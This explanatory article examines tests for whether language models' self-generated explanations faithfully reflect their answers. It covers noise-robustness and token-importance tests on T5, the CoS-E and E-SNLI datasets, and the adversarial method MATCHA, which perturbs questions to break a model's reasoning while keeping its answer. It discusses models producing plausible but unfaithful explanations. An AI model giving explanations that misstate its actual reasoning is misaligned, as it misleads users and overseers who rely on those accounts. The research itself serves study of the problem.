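# Necessary but Not Sufficient Tests for Faithful Model Explanations: Robustness Equivalence and Feature-Importance Agreement

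## Self-explaining models and the meaning of faithfulness

Some language models answer a question and then explain the answer in ordinary language. A typical question from CoS-E, a collection of commonsense questions with human-written explanations, is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The correct choice is "have fun", and the human-written explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained a language model on thousands of such examples. The model also chose "have fun", and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do".

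Training may have left the model with a strong link between friends and fun, in which case the human sentence would describe its choice rather well. But "have fun" is also the only one of the three choices that is grammatical after "trying to", and a model could get the question right from that alone. The explanation would read the same in either case. Someone who only wants the answer can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone who reads explanations to debug a model or to find out whether it relies on a person's race or gender.

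Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two tests that a self-explaining model should pass if its explanations are true accounts of its answers. One compares how noise affects the answers and the explanations, and the other compares which input words matter to each. The value of a result on either test depends on what "true account" means, where the explanations came from, how the model learned to write them, and how their quality is measured.

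### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give extreme examples of each without the other. A copy of all the numbers inside a model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody because nobody could read it. If a researcher asked people how they would solve the problem and presented their reply as the model's reasoning, people would find it entirely convincing even though it had nothing to do with the model.

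Models that learn from CoS-E come close to that last case. People wrote the explanations in CoS-E, and the models are trained to write similar ones. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of text generator as their example of a method that favors plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst outcome. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reasonable explanation, and who believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

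An implausible explanation is not much easier to interpret than a plausible one. If an explanation lists "the" and "a" as the words a model used to judge a film review, either the explanation is wrong or the model did rely on those words, perhaps because of a quirk in its training data. Lyu and colleagues point out that one cannot tell which is true from the oddness of the explanation.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them that the answer was wrong. Yet the highlights reflect nothing about how the system decides. From cases like this, Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules. People should not judge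 faithfulness by looking at explanations, because they don't know how the model reasons, and if they did, they wouldn't need an explanation. The evaluation also should not use the task's correct answers, because a good method must explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg think the field has got stuck by asking whether an explanation method is faithful, yes or no. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out. It will therefore fail to match the computation on some inputs, and a researcher who looks for such an input will find one. Researchers had already found them for several families of methods that score input words by importance. All of these methods fail a strict standard, so that standard doesn't help anyone choose among them.

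They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. It might be faithful enough to be useful for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering. Or it might be reliable only within one neighbourhood of similar inputs, so that a user could trust it there.

The argument gives a good reason to want a scale but doesn't supply one. Jacovi and Goldberg openly left that task to others, and it remains unfinished. Lyu and colleagues found in 2024 that the field still had no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, and that researchers tended to define it through whatever measure they were using. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also calls the operational details under-specified, and proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Sun's Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding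 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every measure is a stand-in with its own assumptions.

Some researchers who accept the graded definition still classify explanations as either faithful or unfaithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines faithfulness as an "extent", and one of its two measures produces a score between 0 and 1. To compare that score with the second measure, which is binary, the study labels the top quarter of explanations in each dataset faithful and the rest unfaithful. This rule labels roughly a quarter of the explanations faithful regardless of how faithful they are overall.

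### Tests that count in one direction

Even if nobody can observe a model's reasoning, researchers can still look for properties that a faithful explanation must have. These properties are necessary for faithfulness, but they may not be sufficient, because an explanation could have them and still be unfaithful.

An explanation should support the answer that the model gave. If a model answers "have fun" and then explains why hamburgers cause indigestion, the explanation doesn't account for the answer. But very little follows if the explanation does argue for "have fun", since a model that chose the answer by grammar could produce the same sentence about friends and good times. Checks of this kind are therefore one-sided tests, which can count against faithfulness but can't establish it.

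Wiegreffe and colleagues present their two tests as a "necessary sanity check", not as proof of faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues likewise place both among tests that can disprove faithfulness but never prove it. They add that, in practice, confidence in an explanation method should grow with the number of tests it passes.

### The questions and the human explanations

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran their experiments on E-SNLI and on two versions of CoS-E. The people who wrote the explanations followed different instructions for each dataset, and the difference shows up in the results.

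E-SNLI is the work of Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*. It adds explanations to an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to choose one of three labels, "label" being the general term for the answer a model predicts:

- Entailment, where the premise implies the hypothesis. A man leans over a pickup truck, so a man is touching a truck.
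- Contradiction, where the two cannot both hold. An adult holds a stick, so that adult is not walking away empty-handed.
- Neutral, where neither relation holds. A woman stands behind a child in a swing, and the hypothesis makes her the child's mother. The explanation in the dataset notes that "woman does not imply mother".

Crowd workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation using those words. Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women", rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women". When they graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations themselves, they found an error rate of 9.62 per cent overall and almost 20 per cent for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the reason or just repeated the premise.

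CoS-E, short for Common Sense Explanations, comes from Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Again, the workers saw the correct answer and were asked why it was the most appropriate one. Version 1.0 has three answer choices per question, with 7,610 training questions and 950 validation questions. Version 1.11 has five choices, with 9,741 training questions and 1,221 validation questions. Rajani and colleagues collected one explanation per question, and about 58 per cent of the explanations in version 1.0 contain the correct answer.

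The quality of the human explanations is uneven. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) worked with the five-choice questions. They found one that asks what you fill with ink to print, where the answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications". They showed 100 of the human explanations to five raters each, and a majority accepted only 16 per cent as support for the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues kept version 1.0 in their study mainly because they did not see this problem there.

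In both collections, the workers explained why an answer is correct, but they could not have explained why a model had given it.

### Two ways to build a model that explains itself

All the models in the study start from T5-Base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, which is small by present standards. T5 treats every task as producing output text from input text. Narang and colleagues had shown that such a model can be trained to explain itself by changing only the format of this text. They put the word "explain" in front of the input, and in the training examples they wrote the label first, then "explanation:", then the reasons. For a negative film review, the target text might be "negative explanation: the acting was terrible".

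A self-rationalizing model, or joint model, produces both the label and the explanation. This design is written I→OR, where I is the input, O is the output label and R is the rationale. A pipeline instead uses two separately trained models. The first writes an explanation from the input (I→R), and the second chooses the label from that explanation (R→O). For CoS-E, the second model also receives the answer choices, but not the question.

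In the pipeline, the answer has to depend on the explanation, because the explanation is the only route from the question to the answer. Researchers call such designs faithful by construction, though Jacovi and Goldberg warn that this kind of claim needs checking like any other. The claim has a gap here, because the pipeline doesn't explain how the first model chooses an answer. To write a good explanation for "have fun", that model must in effect have already chosen "have fun".

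Wiegreffe and colleagues turned away from pipelines for a different reason, which was performance. They compared the label accuracy, in per cent, of a joint model, a pipeline, and a plain model that gives labels and no explanations (I→O):

| Dataset | Label only (I→O) | Joint (I→OR) | Pipeline (I→R, then R→O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 |
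| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 |

On E-SNLI, the choice of design hardly matters. On CoS-E, the pipeline scores more than ten points below the joint model despite having twice as many parameters, and the joint model scores four to six points below the model that gives no explanations.

Part of the pipeline's trouble comes from its explanations. Its first model never receives the labels in training, so it has to infer which label to explain. To isolate this effect, Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the R→O model, which was trained on human explanations, with explanations from different sources. On CoS-E v1.0 it reached 84.84 per cent with human explanations, 62.00 with the joint model's and 53.47 with the pipeline's. The joint model should have some advantage here, because it produces its label first and can then generate an explanation to support that label.

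Part of the problem would remain even with perfect explanations, because a pipeline assumes sufficiency, meaning that the explanation contains everything needed to choose the answer. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" was written to complement a question, and a model that sees only the explanation has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Camburu and colleagues had already noticed the same difficulty with the explanation "A woman is a person", which supports entailment if the hypothesis puts a person in the park and contradiction if the hypothesis says no one is there.

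To measure how much accuracy is lost without the question, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained another model that receives the input and explanation together (IR→O). With human explanations in both cases, accuracy rose by 5.58 points on CoS-E v1.0 (from 84.84 to 90.42 per cent) and by 12.21 points on v1.11 (from 68.63 to 80.84 per cent). On E-SNLI the gain was only 1.05 points, probably because its workers were told to write explanations that make sense on their own.

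These results show that pipelines answer questions like those in CoS-E badly, but not that joint models explain more faithfully. Older evidence on explanation quality is mixed. Camburu and colleagues used an earlier type of network to build one model that predicted a label before explaining it and others that explained first. Explaining first lowered accuracy by a little over two points, but it raised the share of explanations they judged correct from about 35 to about 50 per cent, and to 64 per cent with a better explanation generator. They had picked their joint model for its label accuracy alone, which may account for some of the difference in explanation quality. The case for joint models is therefore that people use them and they work fairly well, which doesn't settle whether to believe their explanations.

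### How a joint model could learn two separate skills

Narang and colleagues warn in their conclusion that their training method does not guarantee that the explanation gives the actual reasons for a prediction, and that the model might "just make up" something that sounds reasonable.

Training rewards the joint model for a correct label and for an explanation that resembles the one a person wrote, but not for any connection between the two. Wiegreffe and colleagues think a large model with parameters to spare could learn to do both tasks well without relying on shared information. One set of parameters could choose "have fun" because it fits the grammar, while another has learned how annotators write about friends and food. Both outputs would look fine and agree with each other, because both tasks are based on the same correct answer.

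The results of Narang and colleagues lend some support to this worry. On E-SNLI, human raters accepted 90 per cent of the explanations from the largest model, compared with 78 per cent of those written by people. The model's explanations also had more words in common with the reference explanations than people's did. Narang and colleagues suspected that the model had picked up incidental habits of the people who wrote the dataset, and did not conclude that it explained better than a person. A model can evidently learn to imitate annotators' explanations very well, and it could do so however it chooses the label.

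Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore use both of their tests to look for label-rationale association, a weaker property than faithfulness. It is a link inside the model between what produces the label and what produces the explanation. Without this link, only luck could make the explanation an accurate account of how the model reached the label. Association is thus necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because an explanation that has this link may still be incomplete or wrong.

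### Putting a number on explanation quality

Testing whether an explanation gets worse under noise, or when important words are removed, requires a measure of the explanation's quality. Word overlap with human explanations is a poor measure. Camburu and colleagues used BLEU, a standard score for overlapping word sequences. Their model scored 22.40 against the human explanations, almost the same as the 22.51 that a third human annotator scored against the other two, although only about a third of the model's explanations were correct.

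Wiegreffe and colleagues started instead from simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. Their observers are two trained models. One receives the input alone and the other receives the input plus the explanation, and the difference in their accuracy is the rationale quality score:

acc(IR→O) − acc(I→O)

A positive score means that the explanation helped. On CoS-E v1.0 the model with the question alone reaches 69.16 per cent, and the model that also receives the human explanation reaches 90.42, so human explanations score 21.26. Before any noise or deletion, the scores are:

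| Dataset | Human explanations | Joint model's explanations | Pipeline's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 7.77 | −0.86 | −1.63 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 21.26 | −6.21 | −12.11 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 19.09 | −6.06 | −12.77 |

Every generated column is negative. A model that receives the joint model's explanation does worse than one that receives no explanation at all.

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the annotators knew the correct answer and many wrote it into the explanation. Rajani and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment and got close to 90 per cent, called the setting unfair for that reason and treated it as an upper bound. Lyu and colleagues call the general problem label leakage, where an explanation can raise an observer's accuracy by giving away the answer, whatever else it contains.

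The negative scores have more to do with a change to ordinary simulatability. The observer tries to predict the correct label instead of the label that the model gave. Wiegreffe and colleagues made this change because a model under heavy noise often produces text with no recognisable label, which leaves the observer nothing to predict. They acknowledge that a low score can therefore mean either that the explanation is poor or that the model gave a wrong answer and explained it well.

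Suppose the joint model wrongly answers "indigestion" and clearly explains how hamburgers upset the stomach. The explanation fits the answer perfectly, but it tends to lower the score because it makes the observer more likely to choose "indigestion" too. The observer was trained on human explanations, which almost always support the right answer, so it has had few chances to learn to ignore an explanation.

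Arithmetic on the published figures suggests that this effect accounts for much of what the score measures. The joint model's score of −6.21 on CoS-E v1.0 implies that the observer given its explanations was right about 62.95 per cent of the time, while the joint model's own labels were right 64.84 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures are 55.69 for the observer and 55.61 for the joint model on CoS-E v1.11, and 90.09 and 90.81 on E-SNLI. The observer is therefore about as accurate as the joint model, as one would expect if the explanations mostly pass on the joint model's answers, right or wrong. Matching averages can't prove that this happens in each case, but it would be a mistake to read a score of −6 as a sign that the explanations explain the model's answers badly.

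The score also uses the correct answers, which an evaluation of faithfulness should not do. This would disqualify it as a measure of faithfulness, but Wiegreffe and colleagues use it to measure quality. One of them rated a small sample by hand and agreed with the automatic score in 82.5 per cent of cases. They leave to future work a version that separates bad explanations from wrong answers and still works when the model's output is badly degraded. Without such a version, anything that makes a model's answers worse can lower the score, even if every explanation still fits the answer it came with.

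## Robustness equivalence: comparing how noise affects answers and explanations

If the same parts of a model produce both a label and its explanation, damage to those parts should harm both, whereas separate parts could fail independently. In the first of their two tests, Wiegreffe and colleagues add increasing amounts of random noise to a joint model's input and check whether its labels and explanations break down at about the same point. A model shows robustness equivalence if, under the same noise, its labels and explanations are either both stable or both unstable.

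### How the test works

Before T5 can process a question, it converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The test leaves the words alone and changes these numbers. It has five steps:

1. Add random noise to every input embedding. The noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance σ², so it pushes numbers up as often as down, and a larger σ² pushes them further. This happens only after training, so the model has had no practice with it.
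2. Let the model write its output. It always picks the likeliest next token, so any change in the text comes from the noise and not from chance in the writing.
3. Split the output at the word "explanation:" into a label and an explanation. Count how many labels differ from the ones the model gave without noise, and how many are correct.
4. Calculate the rationale quality score, which is the accuracy an observer model gains from reading the explanations. The observer sees the question without noise.
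5. Raise σ² and start again.

At each noise level there are four possible cases:

| | Explanation stable | Explanation unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Label stable** | Consistent with a link | Failure |
| **Label unstable** | Failure | Consistent with a link |

Suppose the noise changes the answer to "indigestion", but the explanation still talks about having a good time with friends. Or suppose the answer remains "have fun" while the explanation turns into gibberish. Wiegreffe and colleagues would conclude from either result that the answer and the explanation can't be strongly associated inside the model.

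### The hamburger question under noise

The question about eating a hamburger with friends gives a clean example of a pass. As σ² rises, the joint model writes:

| σ² | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | Label "have fun", explained by "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" |
| 10 | Label "have fun", explained by "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 15 | Label "have fun", with nearly the same explanation as at 0, plus a mention of the hamburger and the friends |
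| 20 | Scraps of the question in place of a label, then "a hamburger is a hamburger" as the explanation |
| 25 | "is the only thing that is", then a long run of quotation marks |
| 30 | "a indigestion:" over and over |
| 35 | "a", then a run of stray punctuation |

Up to a noise level of 15, the label stays the same and the explanation still supports it, though the wording changes. From 20 onwards, neither output is stable. A stable label here must stay identical, while a stable explanation can change its wording as long as its quality holds up.

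Wiegreffe and colleagues published three more examples, which they say they did not cherry-pick, and these are less clear-cut. In one, a person uses a computer to talk to their granddaughter, and the question is what the computer might cause. The correct answer is "happiness". At noise levels from 0 to 15, the model answers "stress" and explains either that a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter or that it is used to talk to people. The answer and the explanation are both stable, which passes the test, but neither version of the explanation gives a reason for "stress".

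Another question is where a man who wants air conditioning during the game would install it. The model answers "house" until σ² reaches 20, when it switches to "movie theatre" and explains that "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie". The explanation is terrible, but it changed to match the new label.

### Results on the three datasets

On CoS-E v1.0, label accuracy falls most steeply between σ² = 15 and σ² = 20, and explanation quality is lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore class both labels and explanations as stable up to 15 and unstable from 20. On CoS-E v1.11, most label changes occur between 10 and 20, and explanation quality is again lowest at 20. The E-SNLI model tolerates more noise, with most label changes between 15 and 30. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the joint model shows high label-rationale association on all three datasets.

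They also describe the curves for accuracy and unchanged labels as almost identical. This must refer to the curves' shapes, because without noise every label is unchanged by definition, although many are wrong.

At high noise, accuracy falls to zero, below the one-third expected from random guessing among three choices. This happens because the model stops writing "explanation:", the delimiter that separates the label from the explanation. Without it, nobody can tell which part of the text is the label, especially when the text mentions several answer choices, so Wiegreffe and colleagues mark the label as wrong.

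This rule can count a correct answer as an error. In the paper's last example, the correct answer to a question about communicating with a boss is "transfer of information". At σ² = 20 and 25, the output still begins with those words but lacks the delimiter, so it counts as wrong. The unstable labels at high noise therefore include both answers that changed and answers that only lost their format. A loss of format is weak evidence of a link between answering and explaining, because the model writes both as one string of text and anything that disrupts its writing is likely to disrupt both.

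Explanation quality falls to a minimum and then rises again. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the observer starts to ignore explanations that have become meaningless and answers from the question alone. At σ² = 30, the repeated word "indigestion" could still push the observer towards a wrong answer, but the punctuation at 35 contains no hint. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat all results beyond the minimum as unstable, whatever the score.

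That is a sensible repair, but it shows how hard the score is to interpret. An observer that ignored the explanation would gain and lose nothing from it, so the score would be about 0. The joint model's explanations score below 0 even without noise, so gibberish could score better than the sentence about having fun. To tell the two apart, a reader has to look at the text or use a rule like theirs.

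### How the choice of quality score affects the result

On CoS-E v1.0, the observer seems mostly to take the joint model's answer from the explanation, whether or not that answer is correct. If it also does so under noise, the quality score will be close to label accuracy minus 69.16, the observer's accuracy without explanations. A drop in label accuracy to 40 per cent would then by itself lower the quality score to about −29.

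In that situation the two curves would fall together because one is nearly a copy of the other. The test could still detect a model that changes its answers while its explanations keep supporting the correct ones, since explanation quality would stay high. It would be much worse at detecting a model whose labels hold steady while its explanations turn into gibberish, because the observer might ignore the gibberish, and the score would then drift up towards 0 instead of falling.

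In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) later applied the same kind of noise to T5 Large, a bigger version of the model. They used ECQA, which has better explanations than CoS-E for the same family of commonsense questions. They were comparing scores for explanations, not testing whether the model was faithful. They proposed a different score, REV, which measures how much new information an explanation adds in support of its label, whether or not that label is correct, compared with a sentence that only restates the question and the label.

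For a model that writes its label first, REV did not drop until σ² exceeded about 20. Chen and colleagues found that under some noise, the model predicted a wrong label and then generated a reasonable-sounding explanation for it. In contrast, as accuracy fell, wrong predictions came to dominate the average rationale quality score on the same outputs, which is expected of a score tied to the correct answers.

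The two scores can therefore lead to opposite results. Suppose a model changes its answer under noise and writes a good explanation for the new answer. Under REV, the label is unstable but the explanation's quality is stable, which is one of the two failures. Under the rationale quality score, a wrong new answer also lowers the explanation's score, so both are unstable and the model passes. The second result seems better, because an explanation should change when the answer does. But the four cases are ambiguous until someone decides whether a stable explanation keeps its content or its quality.

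Some outputs are hard to classify under either definition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about what happens if you do housework all day. The model answers "get tired" up to σ² = 10 and switches to "backache" at σ² = 15. It then explains first that backache is "a condition of being tired" and then that you are likely to get tired from housework, so the explanation partly fits the new answer and partly the old one. The REV score barely changes, falling from 1.36 to 1.29.

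### Missing thresholds and the size of the noise

Wiegreffe and colleagues set no numerical threshold for robustness equivalence. They compare the region where label accuracy falls fastest with the point where explanation quality is lowest, but they don't specify how far apart the two could be before a model fails the test. If the labels had collapsed around 10 and the explanations around 20, readers could disagree about whether the model had failed.

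In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) criticize both of the original tests. They find it surprising that the T5 explanations passed and suggest two possible reasons. One is that the similarity thresholds were loosely defined. The other is that Wiegreffe and colleagues neither gave good reasons for their settings and design choices nor varied them to see whether the results would change. For the noise test, these choices include the Gaussian noise, the treatment of a missing delimiter and the decision to call everything after the minimum unstable. These criticisms don't show that the result is wrong, but nobody knows how easily a different setup would have reversed it.

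The noise levels are also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the embeddings. A variance of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5. That is less than half the size of the signal if the numbers in an embedding typically have a standard deviation of 10, but more than four times its size if they have a standard deviation of 1. Wiegreffe and colleagues don't report the scale of T5's embeddings, so readers can't tell from their figures whether σ² = 20 is mild or severe. Comparing their three models is still reasonable because all three started from T5-Base, but a threshold of 15 or 20 wouldn't apply to a model with different embeddings.

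Dividing the noise by the size of the embeddings would help, though it might not be enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, derived how large an input change can be while the output is still guaranteed to stay within an acceptable range R. They treat reasoning as a repeated step, where each step takes the original input and the result of the step before. For a very long chain of steps, the guarantee holds as long as

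‖δ‖ ≤ R(1 − γ) / C

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the input change, C limits how much one step can magnify a difference in the input, and γ (which must be below 1) limits how much it can magnify a difference carried over from the step before. In a simplified one-layer attention model, γ grows with the size of the input embeddings and of the internal states, and C grows with the size of the internal states. The guaranteed tolerance therefore shrinks as these vectors get larger.

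This is in tension with the simple idea that noise has little effect on large embeddings. Wang and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee for a model much simpler than T5, and their experiments change the wording of prompts instead of adding noise to embeddings, so we can't tell from their result how T5 would behave. But the result suggests that a model's tolerance for noise depends on more than the ratio of noise to signal. It might be fairer to compare two models by finding the noise level that changes half of each model's labels, then seeing how its explanations have changed at that level.

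### Why matching averages don't show that pairs break together

Robustness equivalence is meant to hold for each label and its explanation. If noise changes the label for a question, the explanation for that question should get worse too. However, the published curves show averages over a whole dataset, and very different sets of label-explanation pairs can produce the same averages.

Imagine two models with 100 questions each, at one noise level:

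| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Both stable | 60 | 49 |
| Label stable, explanation unstable | 10 | 21 |
| Label unstable, explanation stable | 10 | 21 |
| Both unstable | 20 | 9 |
| Agreement within pairs | 80% | 58% |

Both models have 70 stable labels and 70 stable explanations, so their average curves would go through the same two points. Label and explanation agree, meaning both are stable or both are unstable, in 80 cases for the first model and 58 for the second. The second figure is what we would expect by chance, because if labels and explanations each have a 70 per cent probability of being stable, independently of each other, both will be stable in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of cases and both unstable in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is 0.52 for the first model and 0 for the second.

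Agreement can vary even more than these two tables suggest. With 70 stable labels and 70 stable explanations, it could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. A gap between the averages is more informative. If 70 labels were stable but only 40 explanations were, at least 30 questions would be mixed cases. Comparing average curves can therefore reveal some failures but can't establish that a model has passed.

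Very low and very high noise levels provide almost no evidence of a link between labels and explanations. If 95 per cent of labels and 95 per cent of explanations are stable, the two must agree in at least 90 per cent of cases, whether or not they are linked. The same is true if 95 per cent of each are unstable. The useful evidence comes from intermediate levels, where the noise has disrupted the output for some questions but not others. On CoS-E v1.0, much of this change happens between noise levels 15 and 20, but the published examples go up in steps of five. The label for one question could change at 16 and its explanation at 19, and both would appear to change at the same step.

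Counting pairs, with smaller steps and a comparison against chance, would be a clear improvement. One could get the chance level by matching each label with the explanation for some other question. But counting pairs requires judging each explanation individually, and the rationale quality score is poorly suited to that. The score for a single explanation is −1 if it makes the observer wrong, 0 if it makes no difference and 1 if it makes the observer right. Chen and colleagues scored 250 explanations written by GPT-3, and 60 per cent got a 0. A 0 can mean that the explanation is useless, or that it is excellent and the observer already knew the answer.

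Even a good count of pairs would need careful interpretation. A label and its explanation might both fail at low noise levels simply because the question is hard, or because all the noise reaches them through the same encoder, the part of T5 that reads the input. A faithful explanation could also fail before its label does, since a sentence has more words to get wrong than a choice among three options.

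### Newer models

No published study appears to have run the full test on newer language models. Chen and colleagues reused the noise procedure, but they applied it to another T5 model and used it to compare scores. Parcalabescu and Frank ran a set of consistency tests on 11 language models but did not include this one. The 2021 result is therefore still based on three small models trained on E-SNLI and CoS-E, and we can't assume it holds for current systems.

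Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested extending their test from noise in the embeddings to edits of the input words. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with larger models, though it doesn't apply the 2021 test itself. Its method, MATCHA, has the model give its answer before its reasoning, as the joint T5 model does. It then searches for a small change to the question that leaves the answer correct but makes the reasoning wrong.

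MATCHA searches for a change to the input that maximises L_c − λL_a. L_c measures how much the change disturbs the model's predictions for the words of the reasoning, L_a measures the same for the answer, and λ balances the two according to the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. One version inserts random tokens into the question and replaces the most influential ones with tokens that increase this quantity. Another language model checks that the question still means the same thing, and a judge model classifies whether the reasoning is wrong. A second version makes small changes to the embeddings and leaves the tokens unchanged.

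In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2, and DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly gives the total as 16. After MATCHA inserts some meaningless tokens, including "amps-bal", the answer is still 16, but the model's reasoning counts Amps-bal as another person with 2 balloons, reaches 18, and then notes that this doesn't match the answer given. Jiang and colleagues report that their changes frequently alter a model's explanation while leaving its answer the same, more so on commonsense and multi-step problems than on logical ones.

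These results are consistent with the pass in 2021. Random noise tests how answers and explanations typically respond to untargeted changes, whereas MATCHA searches only for changes that break the explanation but leave the answer intact. Its successes show that such changes can be found for larger models, but not how often ordinary noise would have the same effect. Because the random-noise test compares average curves, a model could pass it and still have many inputs on which changing a few well-chosen tokens breaks the explanation without affecting the answer.

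## Feature-importance agreement: comparing which input words matter

The noise test disturbs every input word at once, so it can't show which words an answer or an explanation depends on. For their second test, Wiegreffe and colleagues look at individual words. If one process inside a model produces both the label and the explanation, the words that matter for choosing the label "have fun" should also matter for writing the explanation about having fun, and vice versa. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this property feature-importance agreement. To test for it, they score every input token by its influence on each output, hide the tokens that score highest for one output, and measure how much the other gets worse.

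### Scoring tokens with gradients

A language model writes one token at a time. Before writing each token, it calculates a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In these experiments, T5 always writes the token with the highest logit. The gradient of that logit measures how sensitive it is to small changes in the input. Each input token enters the model as an embedding of d numbers, so its gradient also has d numbers, one for each number in the embedding.

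To rank tokens, Wiegreffe and colleagues need one number per token. They use the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the d numbers and ignores their signs:

a(x⁽ⁱ⁾; l) = ‖∇l‖₁

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the embedding of the i-th input token, l is the logit of the output token the model chose, and ∇l is the gradient of l with respect to x⁽ⁱ⁾. The result is an attribution, a score for how much an input token influenced an output.

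A label and an explanation together contain many output tokens, each with its own logit, so the scores for each input token are added up over all of them. Since every output token belongs either to the label or to the explanation, the total splits into two parts:

a(X) = a(X)_L + a(X)_R

X is the whole input, and each term is a list with one score per input token. The label part a(X)_L sums over the label's tokens, and the explanation part a(X)_R sums over the explanation's tokens.

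Take an invented model whose embeddings have only two numbers. Its input is "friends eating fun tasty", its label is "fun", and its explanation is "friends laugh". Suppose the gradients are as follows:

| Input token | Gradient for "fun" | Gradient for "friends" | Gradient for "laugh" | Label part | Explanation part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friends | (0.3, −0.2) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
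| eating | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| fun | (0.9, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.4) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| tasty | (−0.5, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.0) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

For the input token "friends", the label part is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the explanation part is (0.8 + 0.6) + (0.4 + 0.2) = 2.0. If we kept the signs, the label part would be 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, because the two numbers would partly cancel.

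The two most important tokens are "fun" and "tasty" for the label, but "friends" and "fun" for the explanation. The total hides this difference. It also tends to give more weight to tokens that matter to the explanation, because explanations are usually longer than labels and contribute more terms to the sum.

Wiegreffe and colleagues publish the two lists of scores for the hamburger question, each rescaled to add up to 1. For the label, the answer choice "have fun" gets a high score. For the explanation, the scores are spread more evenly over the question, with peaks at words such as "trying". The two lists look rather different even in their own running example.

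### Hiding tokens and retraining

A high score doesn't prove that a token matters. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the token's embedding, whereas people usually call a word important if the model would answer worse without it. Hiding the highest-scored tokens doesn't fully settle the question either, since the model may do worse only because it wasn't trained on inputs with many missing tokens.

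In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this second effect can be. Their image classifier was right 76.68 per cent of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image's pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But new models trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original model couldn't use it because the altered images were so unlike those it was trained on.

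They therefore proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR, which trains a new model on the damaged inputs before measuring accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues adapted it to text:

1. Score the tokens of every training and test input, using the original joint model.
2. Hide the top 10 per cent of tokens in each input behind mask tokens, in the format that T5 met during its general training.
3. Train a new joint model on the masked training set and measure its performance on the masked test set.
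4. Do the same with a random 10 per cent of tokens hidden.
5. Repeat with 20 and 30 per cent.

The paper reports that CoS-E v1.0 inputs average about 14 tokens and E-SNLI inputs about 20, so hiding 10 per cent of the tokens removes only one or two, and hiding 30 per cent removes four to six.

Testing them still takes a lot of training time. Choosing tokens in three ways (by label score, by explanation score and at random) at three levels requires nine new models per dataset. Most CoS-E models trained in less than an hour, but an E-SNLI model took around 30 hours, so nine would take about 270 hours.

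### Checking the scores and testing agreement

Each retrained model produces both labels and explanations, so the same models serve two purposes:

| Tokens hidden | Label accuracy | Explanation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Most important for the label | Checks the scores | Tests agreement |
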